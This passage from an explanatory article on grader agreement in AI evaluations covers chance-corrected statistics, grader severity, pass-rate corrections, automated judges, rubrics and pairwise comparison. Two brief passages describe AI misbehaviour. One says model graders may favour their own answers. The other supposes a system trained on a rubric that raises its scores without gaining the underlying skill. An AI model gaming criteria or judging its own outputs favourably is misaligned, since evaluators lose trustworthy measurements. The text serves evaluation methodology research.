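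Individual evaluators must therefore have accepted between 3.4% and 4.6% of the work, which gives a kappa between 0.14 and 0.36. These limits are approximate, partly because the researchers also audited the deliverables that evaluators had marked as successful. With one evaluator per project and no audit, the average success rate would have been at least about twice as high.

Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents produce more complex work. It will probably also fall simply because agents succeed more often, as would happen in GDPval when models get closer to matching the quality of the professionals' work.

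The evaluators also compared pairs of agents' deliverables, choosing one or calling them equal. They gave the same answer 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choices. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.36. They chose opposite sides only 5.9% of the time, so most disagreements were between a preference and a tie. These comparisons are much better evidence that the evaluators could judge the work than the 94.4% figure, even though the raw agreement is much lower.

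### Research ideas and research papers

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si and colleagues asked language-technology researchers to review short research proposals. To measure agreement, they randomly split each proposal's reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to identify the top and bottom quarters of the proposals, and checked how often the other half's scores agreed. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

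That is a corrected agreement of only 0.12, even though the test leaves out the middling proposals. Si and colleagues use the same method and report 66.0% for the NeurIPS 2021 experiment and 71.9% for a set of submissions to ICLR 2024, or 0.32 and 0.44 after correction. They suggest that proposals are harder to judge than finished papers because reviewers can't see results.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) seems to contain no information about agreement between raters. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central question of two unpublished papers, along with six days and $3,000 of credit for running the model. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a conference and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The study gives a single set of scores for each paper and refers to "both reviewers", so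 each paper seems to have had only one reviewer.

Kirgis and colleagues chose the original authors as graders because conference reviewing is inconsistent, and they cite the NeurIPS experiments as evidence. People who have worked on a question for months will notice more than a hurried reviewer, but they can still be severe and may prefer their own approach. These graders also knew that an agent had written the paper. Scores this low are unlikely to result from ordinary noise, so the verdicts on these papers are probably right. A closer result would need a second grader with no stake in the original work. Kirgis and colleagues have released their material and invited other experts to judge it.

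### Raw and corrected figures side by side

In *RideWay* (2026), a test of how efficiently AI agents complete tasks with software tools, two annotators judged 23 pairs on the agents' use of tools. They agreed on 78.3% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.658 and an alpha of 0.663. The researchers also compared each annotator with an automatic efficiency score. The score matched one annotator on 52.2% of the pairs and the other on 60.9%. This is a difference of two pairs, but the kappas were 0.179 and 0.377.

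With only 23 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the annotators' kappa runs from about 0.39 to 0.92. Small human-graded samples are a common weakness. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature*, three doctoral students graded 20 research ideas, while AI judges graded 900. A correlation based on 20 ideas has a standard error of around 0.2.

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) reports alpha for a different kind of judgement. At least two AI experts rated each work task on how far current systems could automate it and how much human involvement it needed. Alpha was 0.539 for automation and 0.511 for human involvement. The researchers added reviews to keep the standard deviation of each task's ratings at 1 or less, so agreement might have been lower without that rule.

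Agreement can be even lower on questions related to safety. For example, crowdworkers had an alpha of 0.320 on HumanAgencyBench's questions about users' control over their own decisions.

Evaluations of AI systems have long reported agreement as a raw percentage. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reported that the contractors who compared the model's outputs agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that AI judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two early tests of chatbots, about as often as people agreed with one another.

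The table below compares the newer figures. Where researchers published only a raw figure, the last column gives the approximate corrected value calculated above.

| Evaluation | Graders | Type of grade | Statistic | Reported value | Corrected for chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, acceptance | Three trained workers or subject experts | Pass or fail | Percent agreement | 94.4% | No (0.14 to 0.36) |
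| RideWay | Two annotators on staff | Judgement of a pair | Kappa | 0.658 (78.3% raw) | Yes |
| HealthBench | Usually two physicians | Met or not met | Percent agreement | About 78% | No (0.38) |
| GDPval | Three professionals | Win, tie or loss | Agreement with half credit | 70.8% | No (0.39) |
| Remote Labor Index, comparisons | Three trained workers or subject experts | Either side or equal | Percent agreement | 56.9% | No (0.36) |
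| Si and colleagues | Researchers, split into halves | Top or bottom quarter | Agreement between halves | 56.1% | No (0.12) |
| *Future of Work with AI Agents* | At least two AI experts | Rating on a scale | Alpha | 0.539 and 0.511 | Yes |
| MedHELM | Clinicians | Rating on a scale | ICC | 0.43 | Yes |
| HumanAgencyBench | About five crowdworkers | Score | Alpha, one worker against the mean of the rest | 0.320 | Yes |

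Raw agreement is a poor basis for ranking these evaluations by reliability. The Remote Labor Index's acceptance verdicts have the highest raw agreement but may be among the least reliable grades in the table. RideWay and HealthBench both have 78% agreement, but their kappas are 0.66 and 0.38, because RideWay's annotators spread their answers more evenly and so were less likely to agree by chance. The proposals and the comparisons of freelance work have similar agreement, at 56% and 57%, but guessing would give 50% in one case and 33% in the other.

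Reported agreement depends on the formula as well as the graders. GDPval gives half credit when exactly one of two evaluators calls a tie. This happened in 37.2% of the Remote Labor Index's pairs, so the same half credit would add 18.6 points and raise its agreement from 56.9% to 75.5%, above GDPval's 70.8%.

The corrected values are easier to compare, but they don't form a ranking of graders either. GDPval's 0.39 would be about 0.29 if we compared deliverables only within each model. HumanAgencyBench's 0.320 would be about 0.20 if it measured agreement between two individual workers, since most of the other figures in the table measure agreement between two individuals.

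## What does low agreement do to an evaluation's result?

Suppose a company has graders score 100 pull requests by a coding agent and publishes the average. If the graders disagree because they all make occasional slips, the slips mostly cancel out over 100 pull requests. If they disagree because some are harsher than others, the average depends on which graders the company hired, and scoring more pull requests hardly helps.

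The invented components from earlier show how large the effect can be. On a 20-point scale, the variance was 4 for submissions, 1 for graders' severity and 3 for everything else. If k graders each score all n submissions:

variance of the system's mean = 4/n + 1/k + 3/(nk)

The 4/n comes from the choice of submissions and the 1/k from the choice of graders. The remaining errors shrink with every extra grade.

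| Submissions | Graders | Standard error of the mean, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.55 |
| 400 | 4 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.30 |

With four graders, the standard error can't fall below 0.50 however many submissions they score.

The usual way of calculating a standard error leaves out the graders' severity. If an analyst averaged the four scores for each pull request and used only the variation among the 100 averages, the standard error would be about 0.22 instead of 0.55. METR calculated its confidence intervals by resampling patches, so they also don't show how much the results might change with four other maintainers.

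This matters most when a decision depends on an absolute score. Suppose the company will release the agent if its mean score is at least 12, and its true mean is 12.5. With 100 submissions and four graders, the agent has an 18% chance of scoring below 12. Quadrupling the submissions only reduces that chance to 16%, but using 20 graders instead of four reduces it to 5%.

### Comparing two systems

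Severity matters much less if the company only wants to know which of two agents is better and the same graders score both, which is called a crossed design. A grader who takes a point off everything then lowers both agents' mean scores by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change.

If each agent has its own four graders, differences in the graders' severity don't cancel out when the agents are compared. The standard error of the difference is 0.77 points, compared with 0.31 in the crossed design (with 100 separate submissions per agent). Two equally good agents would score more than a point apart about 20% of the time with separate graders, and about 0.1% of the time with shared ones. Once the company has hired the two groups, the difference in their severity is a fixed bias in favour of one agent, and more submissions would only make the company more confident in the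 wrong answer. Similarly, in the story study by Karpinska and colleagues, different crowdworkers scored the human and machine stories, and a real difference disappeared from the scores.

METR's only pytest maintainer reviewed patches from all five models, so the maintainer's overall strictness can't explain why one model did better than another on pytest.

Having every grader score every system only removes severity that applies equally to all the systems. A grader who dislikes one agent's style will still penalise that agent. Automated graders can have this problem too. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their GPT-5-based grader agreed less with human experts when it graded capable OpenAI models, and they cite earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers.

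### More submissions or more graders?

Suppose the company can afford 400 grades per agent. The best way to spend them depends on what it wants to know.

| Submissions per agent | Grades per submission | Standard error of one agent's mean | Standard error of the difference, same graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 1.01 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.51 | 0.64 |

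The best plan is 40 submissions and ten graders for measuring one agent's level, and 400 submissions with one grade each for comparing two agents. In the top row of the table, one person gives all the grades, but for the comparison the company could split the work among ten people, as long as each person scores as many submissions from one agent as from the other. Each grader's severity would still cancel out, and the result would no longer depend on one person's taste.

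Recent research seems to recommend collecting more ratings on fewer items. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that even five to ten ratings per item are too few for many common metrics. With a fixed budget, they got more reproducible comparisons from fewer items with more ratings each, sometimes as many as 100. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated comparisons based on five datasets. For every dataset, 1,000 total ratings or fewer were enough on at least one metric, but the plan with the fewest total ratings almost always used more than ten raters per item.

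In these studies' simulations, people and systems label the same items, such as social media comments that may be toxic, and the researchers test which system's labels are closer to the people's. That is a different question from how people grade the systems' work. Here, extra ratings make the reference labels more precise, and how much precision is needed depends on the metric. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* gives the example of two comments that most raters call toxic, one by a clearer margin than the other. A metric that uses only the majority label treats them as identical. Distinguishing them requires a metric that compares the whole spread of opinion, and it takes many raters to measure that spread.

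So an organiser comparing two agents' average scores shouldn't treat "more than ten raters" as a general rule. Homan and colleagues themselves cite 2014 advice from Lin and colleagues to collect more items with a single label each, though that advice was about training data.

Both studies also treated the ratings of each item as if they came from a new set of people. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tracked raters from one item to the next. They compared a simulated system that answers as people do with one that has 30% of its answers scrambled. In the Stanford toxicity data, where the same people labelled batches of 20 comments, tracking raters increased the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. On DICES, where all 123 raters judged every conversation, it raised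 the p-value for accuracy with 5,000 ratings from 0.019 to 0.045. As in the pull-request example, this happens because 400 grades from four people contain less information than 400 grades from 400 people.

### How wrong verdicts shrink a gap

Random errors in numeric scores don't change the expected difference between two systems, but random errors in pass-or-fail grades shrink it. Suppose graders give the right verdict 80% of the time, on good and bad submissions alike. If 60% of one system's submissions deserve to pass, the graders will pass 56% of them (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40%). If 40% of another system's submissions deserve to pass, the graders will pass 44%, so the measured gap is 12 percentage points instead of 20.

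Scoring more submissions will only measure the 12-point gap more precisely. It can still establish that a gap exists, but that takes nearly three times as many submissions as it would with perfect graders. A majority vote of three graders would bring the measured gap back up to about 16 points, provided their errors are independent.

In general, the shrinkage depends on the graders' sensitivity, which is the share of good submissions they accept, and their specificity, the share of bad ones they reject:

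observed gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

The multiplier in brackets is called Youden's J. If half the submissions deserve to pass and graders' errors are independent and equally common in both directions, J is the square root of kappa. The graders above have a kappa of 0.36 and a J of 0.6.

Pass rates also shift when the two kinds of error aren't equally common. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an automated grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. The grader overrates any system that is right less than 75% of the time and underrates any system that is right more often. A system that is right 25% of the time would get a pass rate of 45%.

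### Correcting a pass rate

In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a formula that reverses this distortion:

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula in two lines. The observed passes are good submissions that graders accept and bad ones they accept by mistake, so the observed rate is a linear function of the true rate. Solving for the true rate gives the formula. For the first agent above, the result is (0.56 − 0.20)/0.60, or 60%.

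METR used a special case of this correction when it divided agents' merge rates by 68%, the share of previously merged human patches that its maintainers accepted. This assumes a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1, meaning that maintainers never accept a bad patch. An observed rate of 34% then becomes 50%. If maintainers accept 10% of bad patches, it becomes (0.34 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10), or 41%. METR couldn't estimate how often maintainers accept bad patches, because it would have needed patches already known to be bad.

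The division also assumes that every merged patch deserved acceptance. If a tenth of them were below the projects' current standards and the maintainers rightly rejected all of those, then they accepted about 76% of the good patches, and dividing 34% by that rate gives a corrected figure of 45%. If maintainers also accept one bad patch in ten, the corrected figure is 37%.

Errors in either assumption would make METR's corrected rates too generous to the agents. The true gap between merge rates and test results would then be wider than the 24 points METR reports after the correction. (Before the correction, it was 34.9 points.)

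Correcting for other problems could raise the agents' rate. If maintainers recognised some of the human patches, and would accept only 60% of good patches they hadn't seen before, a rate of 34% would become 57%. The confidence interval for the 68% is about 54% to 80%, which puts the corrected rate anywhere from 43% to 63%. METR's intervals for its trends don't include this uncertainty.

### Correcting an automated grader

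Researchers now apply the same formula to automated graders, estimating sensitivity and specificity from a sample that people have also graded. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. GPT-5.4's estimated sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. With these values, the formula leaves a raw match rate of 20%, typical for two AI reviewers, at 20%, but lowers a raw rate of 5%, at the low end for pairs that include a human, to about 2%. Even a rather accurate grader can therefore be badly wrong about how often a rare outcome occurs, because many of the cases it reports are false positives. The paper gives both the raw and corrected figures, so readers can see how much the correction changes the results.

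The correction needs many human grades. If the automated grader in Lee and colleagues' example passes half of a very large set of answers, the corrected rate is 33%. If the researchers estimated the grader's error rates from 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, the 95% confidence interval still extends roughly 10 points either side. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) gives a more extreme case, where the specificity estimate for one film catalogue depended on three labels. Three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

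Estimating a grader's error rates once and using them for every system saves money. Lee and colleagues show that this is valid even when the new submissions are better or worse than the old ones, as long as the grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when the errors also depend on which system wrote the answer.

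Suppose 60% of agent A's submissions are good and 70% of agent B's are, but the grader finds B's work harder to judge. The grader is right about 85% of A's submissions and 65% of B's. The observed pass rates are then 57% for A and 56% for B, which puts the weaker agent slightly ahead. A stays ahead if both rates are corrected with the grader's error rates on B's work (73% to 70%) or with those on A's work (60% to 59%). The true order is recovered only when each agent's pass rate is corrected with the grader's error rates on that agent's work.

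Fiedler found a reversal like this in real data, on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, which has known answers. With Mistral Large as the grader, J was 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5. A J of 0.09 means the grader could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. In Fiedler's simulations with a similarly large difference in J between systems, the shared correction was worse than the raw pass rates.

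The version of the correction that saves on human grading therefore depends on an assumption that an organiser can check only by collecting human grades for each system, which reduces the savings. METR's division has the same weakness, because METR estimated the maintainers' sensitivity from patches written by people and applied it to patches written by agents, which may have different faults.

### Is human agreement a ceiling for automated graders?

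People often claim that an automated grader can't agree with a human more than two humans agree with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues apply this standard when they describe their automated grader's 66% agreement as only 5% below the experts' 71%.

But two people who disagree can't both be right, so their agreement rate understates how often each is right. Suppose two experts choose between two deliverables and make independent errors, and each is right with probability a. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

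agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If two equally accurate experts choose between two options, make errors independently, and agree 70.8% of the time, as in GDPval, each is right about 82% of the time. A perfect automated grader would agree with either of them 82% of the time, well above the supposed ceiling of 70.8%, and with the majority of three such experts 92% of the time. A grader that agrees with one expert 65.7% of the time, with errors also independent of the expert's, is right about 74% of the time. Its accuracy is therefore about 8 points below the experts', although its agreement rate is only 5 points lower. These figures are only a rough guide to GDPval, which also allowed ties.

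In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used simulations and found that a model can exceed human agreement, especially when the human annotators are noisy. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) gives a real example. Two annotators classified 100 responses from AI models and agreed on 76%. A panel of AI graders agreed with one annotator on 76% and with the other on 90%.

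That 90% could mean that the second annotator was more accurate than the first, or that the second annotator and the panel made the same mistakes. It isn't possible to tell which from agreement rates alone.

When experts share errors, choosing a grader by its agreement with them can favor the worse grader. Suppose that in 20% of GDPval-style comparisons, the worse deliverable looks more polished and tends to fool people. Each expert picks the better deliverable 82% of the time in the other comparisons but only 18% of the time in these. Two experts still agree 70.8% of the time, because they are just as consistent when they are fooled. But each is now right only 69% of the time, so a perfect grader would agree with an expert only that often. A grader that always picked the worse deliverable in the misleading comparisons and the better one in the rest would agree with an expert 82% of the time.

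Collecting more human grades would make this worse. With enough experts, the majority would be wrong on exactly that 20% of comparisons. The flawed grader would match the majority every time, while the perfect one would match it 80% of the time. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proposes treating accuracy against combined human labels as a lower bound on true accuracy. The bound fails here because the flawed grader would score 100% but be right only 80% of the time.

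Automated graders may share errors with one another too. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, reports a kappa of 0.17 between an expert and another human reader and says that this "caps everything". Yet every model agreed with the expert slightly more than the other human did, so the low human agreement didn't limit the models' agreement with the expert to 0.17. The two strongest models had a kappa of 0.60 with each other. If the models and people measured the same thing with independent errors, we would expect a kappa of very roughly 0.32 between a model and a person, the square root of 0.17 × 0.60. The models' agreement with the expert was only slightly above 0.17, so much of what they agreed on with each other was probably something the people weren't judging. The low human agreement still leaves the researchers without a trustworthy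 reference, and agreement between models can't replace one.

### Testing a grader when people have good reasons to disagree

All these calculations assume that each submission has one right verdict. If several verdicts are defensible, comparing automated graders with a single human label can favour the wrong one.

Suppose people label 100 chatbot replies as toxic or not, and on 30 of them they consider either answer reasonable but choose "toxic" when forced to pick one. One automated grader labels the other 70 replies correctly but marks these 30 "not toxic", so it matches the human labels 70% of the time. A second grader marks the 30 "toxic" but gets ten of the clear cases wrong, so it matches 90% of the time. Graders are usually ranked by how often they match the human labels, which puts the second grader ahead even though it is the only one that made real mistakes.

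In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) recommend letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable. When they tested five commercial models as graders of toxicity, the grader chosen by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one chosen when they accounted for ambiguous cases. The right choice also depends on the grader's job, such as blocking individual replies or estimating how common toxic replies are. A grader that flags as many harmless replies as it misses toxic ones could estimate the overall rate well and still block many harmless replies.

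Another response to disagreement is to test an AI grader only on submissions where people are unanimous. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the turns. On those turns, an AI grader giving yes-or-no verdicts matched them 93% of the time, but it matched less often as the people agreed less. Some of that decline is unavoidable, because a label decided by three votes to two could easily have gone the other way with different people. But the 93% applies only to the easiest quarter of the data, and someone who used the grader on everything would be relying on it mostly where people disagree.

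### Weaker correlations and unstable rankings

Noisy grades also make relationships look weaker than they are, which statisticians call attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × square root of (reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose a developer checks whether an automatic score predicts the quality of pull requests. The true correlation is 0.80, and the automatic score is perfectly repeatable. If one grader scores each pull request and the ICC for a single grader is 0.50, the observed correlation will be about 0.57. With the mean of four graders, which has a reliability of 0.80, it will be about 0.72. A developer who saw the 0.57 might abandon a useful score because of noise in the grades.

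Dividing the correlation by the square root of the reliability undoes the attenuation, but the result depends on the reliability estimate and can exceed 1 if that estimate is too low. The correction also doesn't remove errors that the automatic score and the graders share. If both reward tidy formatting, the correlation will be too high, and the correction will raise it further.

Low agreement reduces correlations much less when they are calculated from each system's mean score rather than from individual submissions. If four graders score 100 submissions from every system, and the systems' true means have a variance of 1, the reliability of those means for comparing systems is about 0.95. A true correlation of 0.80 between the systems' automatic scores and their human grades would then appear as about 0.78. A benchmark can therefore rank systems well even though its graders often disagree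 about individual submissions.

The ranking is less certain when agents' scores are close together. Suppose five agents are spaced half a point apart. In the crossed design, each neighbouring pair has about a 5% chance of coming out in the wrong order. If each agent has its own four graders, the chance is about 26%, so on average about one of the four neighbouring pairs will be in the wrong order.

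A ranking can also be repeatable but wrong. In Freitag and colleagues' study of translations from Chinese, adding crowdworkers would probably have made the crowd's ranking more repeatable without bringing it closer to the professionals' ranking.

### A verdict on a single submission

Averaging over many submissions doesn't make the verdict on any one of them more accurate. If graders are right 80% of the time, the Rogan-Gladen formula can recover the pass rate of 1,000 patches quite accurately, but a fifth of the individual verdicts are still wrong, and the formula doesn't show which ones.

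An accepted patch may be even less trustworthy than that. Suppose only 20 of an agent's 100 patches are good. These graders, who accept 80% of good patches and 20% of bad ones, would accept 16 of each, so half of the accepted patches would be bad.

Safety evaluations often depend on single cases. Suppose one answer in 1,000 gives usable instructions for a weapon, and one grader with a sensitivity of 80% reads each answer. The grader has a 20% chance of missing the dangerous answer. Even then, the share of correct verdicts would be very high, and grading another thousand harmless answers wouldn't help find the one that was missed.

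Adding graders to the same submission helps, as long as their errors are independent. A majority of three graders who are each right 80% of the time is right about 90% of the time, and a majority of nine about 98%. But if a dangerous answer looks harmless to anyone without training in chemistry, nine graders without that training will probably all miss it.

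## What raises agreement, and what does it cost?

A method of raising agreement is worth using only if it also makes the grades more accurate. Most methods take up graders' time, and several can hide errors or spread them from one grader to another.

### Rubrics

Jonsson and Svingby (2007) reviewed 75 studies of rubrics and concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they list separate criteria, fit the task and come with sample answers or training. They also concluded that a rubric alone doesn't make judgements valid. Reddy and Andrade (2010), in *A review of rubric use in higher education*, also found that rubrics can lead graders to interpret students' work in fairly similar ways.

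Marking each criterion separately is not always worth the extra time. The Higher Education Quality Council of Ontario (HEQCO, 2020) says that separate marks are often more accurate for judging individuals, but that a single overall mark is easier and cheaper when only the results for a whole population matter. A developer who wants to know what is wrong with an agent's patches needs the separate marks, but a company that only wants an average may not.

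A rubric can also produce agreement by settling a dispute in advance. In an earlier example, two graders preferred different code changes because one gave correctness 80% of the weight and the other gave it 40%. If a rubric sets the weight at 60%, the changes score 6.0 and 6.6, and both graders must rank the second one higher. They still disagree about how much correctness matters, but the rubric's author has chosen the weight for them.

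Some recent AI evaluations, such as HealthBench, split the judgement into many yes-or-no criteria. This narrows each question, but graders can still disagree. Physicians' kappa on HealthBench's shared criteria was only about 0.38. Totals can also hide disagreement. If two graders disagree on two of 20 criteria, and each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, their totals will match half the time.

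The bigger risk is a fault that no criterion covers. A code change could meet all 20 criteria on a checklist and still delete a user's files. An organiser can guard against this by also asking graders whether they would merge the change and, if not, why. If graders often reject changes that scored well, the checklist is probably missing a criterion.

Ellison's *A systematic review of rubric types and their influence on marking* reports a related complaint from critics of rubrics in education, who argue that rubrics may encourage students to comply strategically with the stated criteria. Panadero and Jonsson (2020) reply in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics* that several critics rely on anecdotes or personal experience. With AI systems, a developer can test the complaint. If training a system on a rubric raises its rubric scores but not its scores from experts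 who have never seen the rubric, the system has probably learned to meet the listed criteria without improving at the underlying skill.

### Training graders

Before the real grading starts, graders can score sample submissions that experienced graders have already marked, then discuss the differences. Exam boards call this standardisation. *Investigating a new method for standardising essay marking using levels-based mark schemes* (Greatorex, Sutch and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a way to maximise marking reliability.

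In *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, Cushing Weigle (1998) had eight experienced and eight inexperienced graders score overlapping sets drawn from 60 essays, before and after training for an English placement exam at UCLA. The study used a many-facet Rasch model to measure each grader's severity separately from their consistency. Before training, the inexperienced graders tended to be harsher and less consistent than the experienced ones. Training narrowed the gap between the groups and made most graders more consistent, but significant differences in severity remained.

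Eckes, a language testing researcher, cites several other studies in which raters differed in severity after training, and one in which the differences persisted over three years.

Suppose such training halves the "everything else" variance in the earlier invented example, from 3 to 1.5, and leaves the severity variance at 1. Consistency for a single grader then rises from 0.57 to 0.73, but absolute agreement rises only from 0.50 to 0.62. It makes sense to train graders to be consistent and to deal with severity by adjusting the scores or having the same people grade every system.

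Training can also teach graders the trainer's mistakes. If the trainer gave samples higher marks for long documentation, agreement will rise as graders learn to do the same. At least some of the samples should therefore contain faults that someone has confirmed by running the code.

The effects of training may fade, so exam boards in England keep checking their markers. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, describe "seeding", in which boards place scripts that senior markers have already marked among a junior marker's work. Organisers can also prevent some errors without training. *Two methods for the practical analysis of rating data* (2003) recommends assigning graders at random and withholding background information about the people they assess, to avoid halo effects and favouritism.

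### Pairwise comparison

When graders choose the better of two submissions, a statistical model can turn their choices into scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If submissions A and B have qualities a and b:

probability that A beats B = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

If A's quality is one point higher than B's, A should win 73% of the time, and if it is two points higher, 88%. Software finds the quality scores that make the graders' actual choices most probable.

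A grader's severity cancels out of this formula. A grader who takes s points off everything judges the two qualities as a − s and b − s, which multiplies every term by e^(−s) and leaves the result unchanged. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, give this as an advantage over marking. Differences in graders' priorities still affect the result.

Education researchers call the method comparative judgement, and they often report very high reliability for it. Whitehouse and Pollitt reported 0.97 for 564 essays and 23 judges. The usual statistic is scale separation reliability:

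scale separation reliability = (variance of scores − average squared standard error) / variance of scores

The dispute is mostly about adaptive comparative judgement, in which software pairs submissions that have similar scores so far. An essay that wins its first few comparisons by luck is then compared mostly with other early winners, and seldom with weaker essays that might beat it and show that its score is too high. As a result, the scores spread out too far and the reliability looks too high. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that the reliability statistic can exceed 0.8 even when the data are random.

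The problem also occurs with real essays. In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher compared two sets of scores for the same 150 exam essays. The reported reliability was 0.97 with adaptive pairing and 0.72 with random pairing, yet the scores from random pairing correlated better with the students' other results in English. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* describes a fix that the team behind the adaptive software later developed.

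Comparative judgement can be reliable without adaptive pairing. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons. They split the judges in each set into two random halves, scored the work separately from each half's choices and correlated the two sets of scores. The median correlation was 0.79, compared with a median scale separation reliability of 0.91. Much of that gap arises because each half has only half the data, and correcting for this with the Spearman-Brown formula raises 0.79 to 0.88.

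These figures describe scores that combine many judgements, so they aren't comparable to agreement between two individual graders. Kinnear and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that a reliability of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per submission, and 0.90 takes 26 to 37. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* adds that the reliability statistic may be too high when judges apply different standards.

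Benton and Gallacher doubt that comparing essays is a better way to judge them than marking. They converted ordinary marks from 17 examiners into artificial comparisons, in which the essay an examiner had marked higher won. With the same number of judgements per essay and the same statistical model, the artificial comparisons predicted students' other results about as well as real ones did. The benefit seems to come from collecting many quick judgements and adjusting for differences between judges, which an organiser could also do with ordinary scores.

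Walland (2022), in *Judges' views on pairwise comparative judgement and rank ordering*, notes that scores from comparisons contain less diagnostic detail about each submission and make it less clear how examiners reached their decisions. To find out whether the best submission is good enough, an organiser can include in the comparison a few code changes that maintainers consider just good enough to merge, and see which submissions score higher.

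### Combining several graders

Adding graders takes less extra time if each one has less to do. Walland and Benton tested a simplified mark scheme in which examiners chose a level for content and another for technical accuracy, but not an exact mark within either level. Grading took 3.1 minutes per essay, compared with an estimated 8.9 minutes under the detailed scheme, so three people could grade an essay in about the same total time that one normally takes.

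| Method | Judgements per essay | Hours per 1,000 essays | Reliability | Correlation with marks for a similar essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed mark scheme | 1 | 149 | Not measured | 0.60 to 0.64 |
| Levels only | 1 | 52 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Levels only | 3 | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Pairwise comparison | 4 | 122 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Pairwise comparison | 10 | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Ranking packs of ten | 3 | 153 | 0.80 | 0.58 |

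The three simplified marks predicted students' performance on the similar essay significantly better than the single detailed mark did. How the new methods compare with each other is less certain, because each was tested on different essays and the reliability figures are on different scales. An earlier study, *Marking reliability studies 2017*, found that none of the three methods it compared (marking, ranking and pairwise comparison) was clearly best.

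Averages and majority votes give every grader equal influence. In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed weighting graders by their estimated error rates instead. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, were interested in patients' records, where nobody knew the true answers. Their method alternates between two steps, which Toloka's *crowdkit* documentation sets out for crowdworkers' labels:

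1. Estimate the probability of each possible true label for every submission, using the graders' answers and their current error rates.
2. Estimate each grader's error rates again, treating those probabilities as the best available answer key.

The software can start from the majority votes, and it repeats the steps until the estimates stop changing.

Passonneau and Carpenter give a numerical example of the first step in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, and the example applies equally well to code review. Suppose 20% of code changes are faulty, and two graders reject a change while a third accepts it.

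| Grader | Verdict | Rejects faulty changes | Rejects sound changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Reject | 75% | 40% |
| Second | Reject | 65% | 30% |
| Third | Accept | 90% | 20% |

If the change is faulty, the probability of these three verdicts is 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10. Multiplying by the 20% share of faulty changes gives 0.00975. For a sound change, the same calculation is 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80, or 0.0768. The probability that the change is faulty is therefore 0.00975/(0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, even though two of the three graders rejected it.

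The Dawid-Skene method also stops careless graders from influencing the result. A grader who approves 90% of both good and bad work gets a full vote under majority rule but has no effect on the Dawid-Skene estimate.

But the basic method assumes that graders' errors are independent once we know the true label. If a panel has two experts who look for bugs and five novices who all reward tidy formatting, the novices will agree with one another most, so the software is likely to treat tidiness as the truth and rate the experts as inaccurate. Including some submissions with known answers can reveal this problem. The method also assumes a single true label, so it treats a defensible minority opinion as an error.

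### Discussion and adjudication

If two graders discuss every disagreement until they settle on one verdict, their agreement will be 100%, whether or not the verdicts are correct. Suppose each grader gives the correct pass-or-fail grade 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. They initially agree on 74.5% of submissions. If the more confident grader always wins the argument, and is right in half of the disagreements, the final verdicts are still only 85% accurate.

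Discussion helps when the graders have evidence to share. If they can demonstrate bugs to each other, and so resolve 80% of disputes correctly, accuracy rises to about 93%. To find out whether accuracy has risen, the organiser has to check the final verdicts against known faults.

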